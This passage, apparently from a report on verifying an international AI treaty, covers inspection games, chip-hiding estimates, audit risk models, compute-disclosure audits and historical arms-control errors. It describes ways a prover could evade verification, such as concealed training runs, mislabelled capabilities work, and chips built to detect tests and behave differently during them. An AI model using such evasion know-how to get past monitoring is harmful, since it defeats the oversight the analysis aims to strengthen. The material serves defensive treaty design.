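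Nobody can measure G and L for a foreign government. L includes the end of the agreement itself, which is a greater loss for a state that fears its rival would win an open race than for one that expects to win. The relevant p is the cheater's estimate, so a state that wrongly thinks it has found a perfect hiding place will not be deterred, even if the verifier would catch it. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying agreements that would be hard to protect than for choosing between a 94 and a 96 per cent chance of detection.

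### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Ordinary statistical tests are designed for faults that occur by chance, but a state can study the test and choose its violation to avoid detection. *Inspection games* are mathematical models of this contest between inspector and state. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace them to arms control work in the 1960s and present them as an extension of statistical testing. People have since applied them to insurance, accounting and pollution.

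Melvin Dresher, an American mathematician, analysed one of the earliest inspection games in 1962. In his game, an inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can violate the rules in at most one period, and it can count the visits as they happen.

The smallest case has two months and one visit. The cheater scores 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for complying. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the cheater violates in the other and scores 1.

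Now suppose the inspector comes in the first month with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the second. If the cheater violates immediately, its average score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it waits, there is a 1/3 chance that the inspector uses up the visit in the first month, and the cheater can then violate safely in the second and score 1. Otherwise the cheater knows the inspector will come in the second month, so it complies and scores 0, which again makes its average 1/3. Randomizing the visit therefore reduces the cheater's average score by two-thirds without any extra visits.

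The cheater still gains on average because it can see when the inspector has no visits left. If it couldn't, the inspector could choose the month by tossing a coin, and the cheater would score 0 on average whatever it did. This favours checking records over visiting sites. A verifier that already holds the prover's commitments can choose its samples later, so the prover can't wait for the checks to run out before cheating.

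Unannounced visits are still much better than a fixed schedule. If inspectors come to a data centre on the first of every month, a 29-day run can start on 2 January and finish before they return. Suppose they instead make each day's decision at random, with a 1 in 30 chance of a visit. The effort is about the same, but the chance of at least one visit during the run is

1 − (29/30)²⁹ = 63 per cent.

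If the run also left evidence that stayed detectable for another 60 days, such as temperature records or unusual wear, inspectors would have 89 days to find it and a 95 per cent chance of visiting in that period. The IAEA similarly calculates the chance of selecting an event from how often inspectors act and how long the evidence lasts.

After ten years without a violation, a government may see little reason to keep paying for inspections, and once it cuts them, cheating becomes worthwhile. A treaty can reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of inspections that applies to both sides however good past results have been.

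### Estimates for covert AI projects

Published figures for secret AI projects mostly concern what share of the world's chips a state could hide. This is different from the chance that someone would discover the project.

The most detailed attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A scenario describes a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

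This estimate depends on several favourable assumptions. Most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, so a secret project can't easily grow. They also send auditors to each other's data centres and use monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to get ready. The estimate deliberately assumes that the United States makes good decisions throughout, while China may try to cheat.

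In a podcast summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is now in large data centres that states could declare. A state preparing to cheat could move some of those chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips are untraced, which would be 5 per cent of the world's stock and more than three times the share in Plan A.

Even 1.5 per cent would be too much for the agreement in the running example, because those 15,000 of the state's million chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 19 days. Plan A can tolerate this because it uses a different standard for a significant violation. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan assumes that the other side has hidden as much as it can and aims to finish its own work before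 then. Better algorithms could shorten that period even if no more chips were hidden.

The time a violation takes also affects how much a verifier can expect from its intelligence services. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret project. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent, which might well deter a state. Over a 29-day training run it is less than 2 per cent. If the state first spent two years collecting chips and preparing a building, the chance would be about 36 per cent by the time the run began, so the verifier would be most likely to discover the project before training started.

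## How the standard differs from a financial audit

Financial auditors face a milder version of the verifier's problem. They check samples of records that a company has prepared about itself, knowing that some companies lie. Several proposals for checking AI companies borrow from auditing because it has detailed rules and a long history of mistakes to learn from. But unlike a state prover, a company that deceives its auditor usually has to hide the fraud from its own government too.

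### What an audit promises

An audit is meant to give *reasonable assurance*. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries use, describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), uses almost the same words in *AS 1000*. Neither standard expresses this level as a percentage.

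A financial audit gives assurance only about *material* misstatements, meaning those that could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Materiality therefore sets a threshold, as "significant violation" does in a treaty, but it isn't only about size. Under the IAASB standard, even a tiny fraud is ordinarily material if senior managers committed it, because it casts doubt on their integrity.

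A treaty could include a similar rule. Suppose the state in the running example knowingly reported 100 chips as idle while they were training a model. In 29 days those chips would do only 1 per cent of a significant violation, but the lie would give the verifier a reason to distrust the rest of the declaration. It would be difficult to show that the false report was a lie and not a clerical error.

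Both boards acknowledge that an audit can miss fraud. The IAASB accepts that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than honest error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees, because managers can alter records and override the controls that stop others. Collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. PCAOB's *AS 2401* gives the examples of several employees who tell the auditor the same misleading story, and an outside firm that confirms a false figure.

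A treaty verifier has to expect forged records from the start, while a financial auditor doesn't have to look for them. Auditors must investigate if they notice something odd, such as duplicated serial numbers, but the IAASB doesn't require checks designed to find fake documents. The PCAOB adds that auditors are not trained to be experts in authenticating documents.

### The audit risk model

*Audit risk* is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* relates it to three other risks:

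- *Inherent risk* is the chance of a material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls.
- *Control risk* is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch it.
- *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's own checks miss it.

The PCAOB says only that audit risk depends on these, but teaching material such as *Materiality and Audit Risk* multiplies them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

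Suppose a firm has an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.5, and the auditor wants an audit risk of at most 5 per cent. The detection risk can then be as high as

0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose the prover is a state that runs its own controls. Those controls offer no protection if the government itself is cheating, so control risk is 1. The verifier also shouldn't count on the state's good intentions, so inherent risk is 1 as well, and the whole 5 per cent has to come from detection risk:

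0.05 ÷ (1 × 1) = 5 per cent.

An inherent risk of 1 is a planning assumption and doesn't mean the state is certainly cheating. If the verifier instead put the chance of cheating at only 10 per cent, it could accept a detection risk of 50 per cent and still meet its target. But a state that knew it had an even chance of escaping detection might decide to cheat, which would make the 10 per cent estimate wrong.

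In the firm's case, the audit risk of 5 per cent is the chance that the accounts are wrong *and* the auditor misses the error. When the accounts are wrong, the auditor misses the error 12.5 per cent of the time, so the detection probability is 87.5 per cent, not 95 per cent. The figure to compare with a soundness error is 12.5 per cent.

In the earlier sampling example, meeting the stricter target of 5 per cent detection risk, rather than 12.5 per cent, takes only about 44 per cent more random checks (299 instead of 207).

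The bigger problem is that the risks may be connected, as they normally are when the prover is a state. In a company, managers who have overridden the controls can often prepare the auditor's evidence as well. If this raised the firm's detection risk from 12.5 to 50 per cent, its audit risk would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, four times the target.

### How companies have fooled their checkers

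Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The money was supposed to be in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks said Wirecard was not a customer and the documents showing otherwise were forged. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, and did not ask a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums for Wirecard to confirm the balances directly.

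Asking the bank directly would probably have exposed the fraud, because Wirecard didn't control the bank. In the running example, the verifier might ask the weather service whether it ordered 29 days of forecasts. That would be a useful check on a company acting alone, but a government could tell the weather service to say yes.

Volkswagen's fraud involved a physical measurement. The company sold diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems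 for more than a year, and confessed only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

AI chips could also be built to detect a test and change how they run in order to pass it, so a verifier's test jobs should look like ordinary work. The case shows that a cheater can keep offering innocent explanations long after someone has the right measurement.

Famous frauds don't show how often audits go wrong. The best regular figures come from the PCAOB, which inspects a selection of audits each year and reports the share in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates for the six largest firms in the United States:

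| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) puts the rate across all inspected firms, including smaller ones, at 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

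These figures show that trained professionals, who know that an inspector may review their work, quite often sign an opinion without enough evidence for it. They are not false accept rates, because a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, as the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. An auditor who skips half the checks on an honest company has done a bad audit but still reached the right answer. The deficiency rate for a typical audit is also probably lower, since the PCAOB picks most audits because they look risky.

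The latest improvement is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's fall from 20 to 8 per cent at 1 in 14,000. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The post suggests that inspectors may also have become more lenient. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of that body's board members and cut its budget. The post calls this explanation speculative because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

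If a treaty's inspectors reported fewer problems each year, outsiders might also be unable to tell whether compliance was improving or the inspectors were under pressure to find less.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason not to upset the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

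The two-year trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly placed about half under a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

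Auditors in the old system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

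The trial made these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. It is still unusually good evidence that auditors measuring the same kind of plant report much more honestly when their incentives change.

Two rival states that inspect each other don't have this conflict of interest, since neither is the other's paying client, but they may have others. A government that wants to leave an agreement may be glad to find violations, and one that has staked its reputation on the agreement may prefer to find none. If the two states hand the work to an international body, the conflict can return, because that body may depend on both for its budget. The body could copy the Gujarat system by assigning inspectors to sites at random and having a second team repeat some of their measurements. Repeat measurements are particularly useful because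 they expose inspectors who exaggerate violations as well as those who ignore them.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts audit the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. The paper defines four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it deserves.

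AAL-1 matches the best outside assessments AI companies undergo today, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for companies building such systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the higher levels, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

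A treaty verifier would need something like AAL-4, the top level, from the beginning, because it can't rely on the prover's honesty. But Brundage and colleagues judge that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They call for research to make these levels feasible and for early trials at the leading companies. AAL-4 would be even harder to reach if a government helped its companies deceive the auditors.

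Some of their other proposals would suit a treaty sooner. They want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, which can happen within days. In the running example, a finding that a data centre only answers customers' questions might lapse when new chips arrive.

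### Audited compute disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes auditing how AI companies use their computing power. Companies would log everything their chips do and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. The aim is to slow AI development by limiting *capabilities* work, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. In the paper's example, a company that uses 66 per cent of its computing power for this work would cut that to 20 per cent and use more of its chips to serve customers.

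Each log entry would record who ran a job, on which chips, for how long and with what data. The company would then classify each job, using both AI and human reviewers. It would publish a report describing perhaps 30 projects it had classified as harmless, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used.

The auditor described in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) must check that the computing it can see matches the company's breakdown, and that there is no other computing it can't see. These checks correspond to a treaty verifier's search for false declarations and undeclared work.

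Dean and Larsen consider seven attacks, most of them on the logs, but they worry most about two that target other parts of the scheme. A company could do its capabilities work on someone else's computers, or it could label that work as something else. Lifland gives an example related to the first, in which a company uses another firm's AI models for its own research. Dean and Larsen warn that both attacks can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as staff find ways to meet the target that defeat its purpose. They recommend that companies state in each report that they are doing neither, so that a company doing either would at least have made a false statement, rather than just conveniently overlooked the problem.

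Mislabelling is possible because the limit depends on what a computation is for. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to hold up when companies try to reframe their work. It counts some harmless work as capabilities to avoid missing real capabilities work. The two-state rule in the running example avoids part of this problem because it counts the operations in a training run whatever the model is for, but the verifier still has to tell training from other work.

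Dean and Larsen concede that their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even when the pressure to cheat is significant. That figure is an estimate and has not been tested against real attempts to cheat.

Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities might actually be using 26, which is still far below 66. In the running example, the same error would cover 60,000 of the state's million chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than five days. A method that can verify a large cut in a company's research may therefore be unable to rule out a single hidden training run.

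The scheme also relies on the law. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where the law punishes false statements, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures or under new regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check their companies more carefully if mistakes could make them personally liable. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or that staff might conspire without telling them.

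### What states can borrow and what they lack

The audit practice of asking outsiders directly transfers well to treaty verification. A verifier should choose outsiders whom the prover can't command, such as foreign chip manufacturers, equipment suppliers and customers. Their records won't show what a chip computed, but they can contradict a false count of the state's chips.

Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who can't get enough evidence to form an opinion must say so or withdraw. A treaty verifier also needs a way to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, without clearing or accusing the state. In the running example, only about three of the verifier's 299 checks land on the hidden run, so a state that could block three or four checks could often remove all the evidence against it. A report of 295 clean results that left out the blocked checks would be accurate but very misleading.

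Auditors must also document their work so that others can review it. The same practice would help a treaty verifier defend a disputed conclusion to other countries.

The legal power behind a financial audit is much harder to reproduce between states. A court can order people to hand over documents or testify, and can imprison managers who lie. Investors can sue a careless auditor. After Wirecard, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other important clients. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. These punishments came late, but managers and auditors elsewhere know about them, which gives them a reason to be honest and careful in every audit.

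A state prover controls its own police and prosecutors, and often its courts. It can forbid its engineers from speaking to inspectors, and a foreign government can't compel testimony from an official who stays in their own country. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case, and they have no police to enforce a judgment.

National law can still help when a company hides a training run from its own government. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to criminalize the activities it bans. An AI agreement could likewise require each state to criminalize false declarations and protect whistleblowers. A government would have good reason to use these laws against a company that deceived it, but it would have a strong incentive not to if it had ordered the run itself.

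To penalize a government, the agreement has to rely on measures that don't need that government's cooperation. The countries that make advanced chips could agree to stop deliveries whenever inspectors lose access. This would pressure a state that still needed new chips, but not one that could make its own or already had enough for the run.

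## Missed programmes and false accusations in the historical record

Nobody can measure the error rate of an AI treaty before it exists. But governments have spent decades judging whether other states were secretly building weapons or breaking arms control agreements, and enough is now known to tell whether many of those judgements were right. The table sorts nine well-known cases and shows roughly how long the truth took to emerge.

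| | The state was violating | The state was not violating as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Others accused or suspected it | Krasnoyarsk radar (6 years) | Soviet test yields (over 10 years); yellow rain (accusation never withdrawn); Novaya Zemlya (11 weeks); Kumchang-ri (9 months); Iraq in 2002–03 (2 years) |
| Others missed it or cleared it | Iraq before 1991 (9 years); Soviet biological weapons (16 years); al-Kibar (6 years) | Mostly forgotten, such as correct American estimates in the 1960s that West Germany would not build a bomb |

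National governments and their intelligence services made all five false accusations. International inspectors share the blame for two of the missed programmes, in Iraq and Syria, although in both countries they saw only the sites the government had declared. Nobody inspected the Soviet biological laboratories.

### Three programmes that outsiders missed

Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium in the early 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre about twice a year and reported that no declared material had gone missing. That was broadly right, but Iraq was doing the secret work in other buildings, some of them on the same site. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors who entered Iraq after its defeat eventually found more than 20.

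Analysts missed Iraq's programme partly because it separated uranium with huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then dropped it as too inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that a state needn't train AI the way companies do.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation for ten years but did not know the programme's size until defectors described it. A laboratory director defected to Britain in 1989,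 and Biopreparat's deputy director, Kenneth Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. According to Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, several senior defectors gave accounts that supported one another and described a massive programme.

Syria started building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. It hid the reactor inside an ordinary-looking building and buried the cooling pipes. American analysts noticed the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was for until 2007, when Israel obtained photographs from inside. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September, before the reactor had operated. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Detection narrowly succeeded at al-Kibar, if the standard is whether the other side found out in time to act.

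### Two errors in reading seismic waves

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American seismologists estimated the yield of Soviet tests from the waves that reached distant stations, using a formula of the type

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield).

They knew a and b from tests in Nevada, where b is about 0.75. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits waves better. The same explosion therefore registered about 0.35 higher on the magnitude scale in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula there multiplies the estimated yield by

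10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9,

which makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons. American officials made some allowance for the difference, so their actual error was smaller, but in 1984 the Reagan administration still told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

Research had pointed to this bias in the 1970s. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, recall that it took more than ten years of wrangling to change the government's procedure. In 1988 American scientists travelled to Kazakhstan and measured a Soviet test with a cable buried close to the explosive. This gave them a direct check on the seismic estimates, whereas more measurements from a distance would have repeated the error.

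On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has a nuclear test site. Two days later the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably tested a weapon, according to *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997). The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

There was already evidence against a test. A prototype international data centre in Virginia had automatically located the tremor about an hour after it happened, and within days its experts confirmed that the tremor came from under the Kara Sea, where the water is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim explain that a secret test there would have needed a vast drilling operation. The seismic waves also had the pattern of an earthquake, and an aftershock followed four hours later.

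The suspicion had some basis, since an outside panel appointed by the CIA director agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the test site in mid-August. Russia called these permitted tests, similar to ones in Nevada, according to the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime*. American officials had mistaken two real events, the experiments and a tremor about 130 kilometres away, for one. On 4 November the CIA announced the panel's conclusion that the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear, though the panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

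This false alarm damaged confidence in a monitoring system that had worked. Richards and Kim thought the episode showed that seismologists could detect very small tests near the site, yet some people used it to argue that nobody could verify a nuclear test ban.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow rain that fell from aircraft and killed people, and laboratory analysis had apparently found the poisons, called trichothecenes, in samples from the region.

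*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) sets out the case against the accusation. In January 1982 a British government scientist found under a microscope that a sample was mostly pollen. American officials proposed that the Soviets had added pollen to help the poison stay in people's lungs. A Yale zoologist suggested a simpler explanation, that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 1984 Meselson and two colleagues watched wild honeybees in Thailand release a shower of droppings that covered an acre or more.

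The chemical evidence was also weak. The US Army's chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples. Most of the positive results came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had reported the poisons in nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. According to an internal American report of 1987, the same laboratory had also found them in 24 of 146 controls (16 per cent), who had not reported an attack. With so many positives among the controls, the results could not show that an attack had taken place. Contaminated equipment might explain the positive results, since the laboratory had worked with much larger amounts of the same poisons.

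The first interviewers spoke only to refugees whom the interpreters had picked as eyewitnesses, and asked where they were "when it happened". When a later American team went back to check, one man who had reportedly witnessed attacks on a village said he had only heard about them. Haig's report had also claimed that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. This would have been strong corroboration if the refugees had known the dates, but three families who had lived ten metres apart couldn't agree to within four months when the later team asked them when an attack had happened.

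Tucker leaves the question more open than Meselson and Robinson do. Some of the original analysts stood by their conclusion, and Tucker suggests that the Vietnamese might have used some other chemical. But the public evidence for the specific charge of toxin warfare, which the United States has never withdrawn, is very weak.

Throughout this dispute, the Soviet Union was in fact violating the same convention at Biopreparat, on a growing scale. Sceptics of American claims could also be wrong. In the 1980s Meselson found it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but he later led the team that disproved this.

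### Two suspected weapons programmes and a real violation

In 1998 American officials worried that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, might be part of a secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea refused to let them in. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that the North then asked for $300 million for a visit and settled for food aid, which eventually came to 600,000 tons. Fourteen Americans inspected the site in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. A second team found it unchanged a year later.

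It is debatable whether this counts as a false accusation, because the United States had expressed a suspicion without reaching a firm finding. The visit also could not establish what the tunnels were for. The State Department's spokesman, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), pointed out that construction was not far enough along for nuclear equipment to be expected. Still, the inspectors could confirm with confidence that there was no reactor, which was not possible from satellite images.

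The case against Iraq in 2002 was much more definite. American intelligence agencies concluded that October that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their evidence included purchases of aluminium tubes, a defector's story about mobile laboratories, and weapons that Iraq could not account for. The tubes were for rockets, and the defector had invented the story. Iraq had destroyed its old weapons in 1991, largely in secret and without keeping adequate records.

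IAEA inspectors correctly reported on 7 March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. Weapons inspections had resumed there in November 2002 after a four-year break, which followed a dispute partly about spying. The invasion began 13 days after the report. In autumn 2004 an American-led search team concluded that the alleged weapons stockpiles did not exist.

The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that a government's accusation can also be right when the other side denies it. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989. The case was easier than most because the radar was enormous and its location and direction were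 themselves the violation, whereas a forbidden training run has no such outward sign.

### How often intelligence estimates are wrong

The most useful counts come from Miller (2021), who checked 199 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons or would come to want them. Almost 80 per cent were right. Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives enough detail to work out both kinds of error:

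| Period | False alarms among countries not seeking weapons | Misses among countries seeking weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| 1960–66 | 8 of 100 (8%) | 13 of 56 (23%) |

False alarms became much rarer, while the miss rate hardly changed. The analysts seem to have become better at distinguishing countries with programmes from those without, because if they had merely become more reluctant to accuse, they should have missed more real programmes. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Spy satellites seem unlikely to explain much of it, even though they arrived at about the right time, because they were used to watch countries such as China and India, while many of the improvements were in judgements about allies such as Canada, Japan and West Germany.

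The early analysts were also far too sure of themselves. When they stated without qualification in 1957–58 that a country wanted or would seek the bomb, they were right 6 times out of 14. Overconfidence is still common among people who do this work. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found it in more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials.

The 23 per cent miss rate does not imply a 77 per cent chance of detecting a secret training run. Many of the countries in Miller's data were American allies, the same countries appear repeatedly, and analysts were often predicting what a government would want within ten years. A rival's hidden 29-day run would be much harder to detect.

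In *Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference version of a 2014 article, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on the weapons programmes of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports a 2010 count by Montgomery in which nine of the 16 were overestimates. The 2006 and 2014 versions both attribute much of the error to the influence of existing policy on analysts' conclusions.

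Alexander Bollfrass, another political scientist, came to almost the opposite view in an article for Good Authority. Bollfrass calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

These results differ partly because Montgomery counted countries, so one bad exaggeration can outweigh years of sound reporting, whereas Bollfrass counted estimates. Many of Montgomery and Mount's overestimates also concern real programmes that moved more slowly than analysts feared, which is a milder error than accusing an innocent state. The balance of errors also changed over time in Miller's data, from 18 false alarms and 4 misses in the 1950s to 8 false alarms and 13 misses in the 1960s. Treaty designers therefore can't assume that intelligence will always err on the side of suspicion.

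Later events can also change how a warning is judged. In 2010 Montgomery considered the American warnings of the early 2000s about North Korean uranium enrichment dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant makes it harder to count the warnings as exaggerated, though it doesn't prove that they were right about the timing.

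### What the record leaves out

The nine cases can't provide an error rate. People remember them because something went badly wrong or because the argument was bitter, so the count of five false accusations and three misses doesn't show which is more common. Friedman gives a related warning about single cases. A general who predicts victory and then loses may have judged poorly or been unlucky, and only a large set of predictions can show which is more likely.

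Misses are especially easy to undercount, because a missed programme can be counted only after someone discovers it. Outsiders learned the truth about Iraq through a war, about Biopreparat largely through defectors, and about al-Kibar through photographs from inside the building. Otherwise, the record might now show all three as cases where outsiders correctly judged that there was no significant programme. Nobody knows how many other programmes ended undiscovered.

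The historical record also omits successes that drew no attention. Bollfrass observes that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures, not the ordinary level of competence. The choice of cases can have a similar effect. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states thought to have sought nuclear weapons, so their sample excludes every country that never sought them and that analysts correctly ignored.

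Some estimates cannot be scored because they are too vague to be wrong. Miller set aside 54 estimates, about a fifth of the total, because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". In *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a 2021 comparison of three countries' intelligence on India and Argentina, Bollfrass remarks that the West German service offered so little analysis of India that it had few chances to make a mistake. Treaty inspectors who know they will be scored may also be tempted to write vaguely or say little.

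### Shared assumptions and honest states that hide things

Agreement among several intelligence services is weaker evidence than it seems when they all start from the same assumption. Before India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, American and West German analysts assumed that India would not use foreign technology for an explosion when it had promised to keep that technology for peaceful purposes. British analysts mostly agreed, and removed a passing doubt before sharing their assessment with allies. India held that a "peaceful" explosion broke no promise, and used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The shared assumption led to the same kind of common failure as in the sampling calculations.

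A miss can also lead to a false alarm later. Bollfrass finds that after the 1974 test, analysts overestimated how eager India was to build an arsenal, partly to make up for failing to foresee the explosion. Something similar probably happened with Iraq. Analysts who had been badly wrong about it in 1991 were not inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt in 2002. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA volume on its own Soviet analysis, describes a more general reason for overestimating threats. Analysts thought that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary precautions, but in Iraq the overestimate led to a war.

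Iraq made the error easier by being evasive with inspectors. Although it was innocent of the main charge, it wanted Iran to go on fearing weapons that Iraq no longer had. In a stranger case, Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant that only about a dozen people fully knew about, although Bollfrass thinks it probably never intended to build a bomb. Its motives were largely nationalism and resentment of American pressure.

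A state that complied with an AI agreement might also have something to hide. In the running example, it might refuse to explain what 10,000 chips had been doing because it had used them to break codes, or it might delete the logs of an embarrassing but legal project. The verifier would see much the same evidence as if the state had carried out the forbidden run. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed weapons it really had destroyed, so states should keep good records even of permitted work.

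### What access can settle

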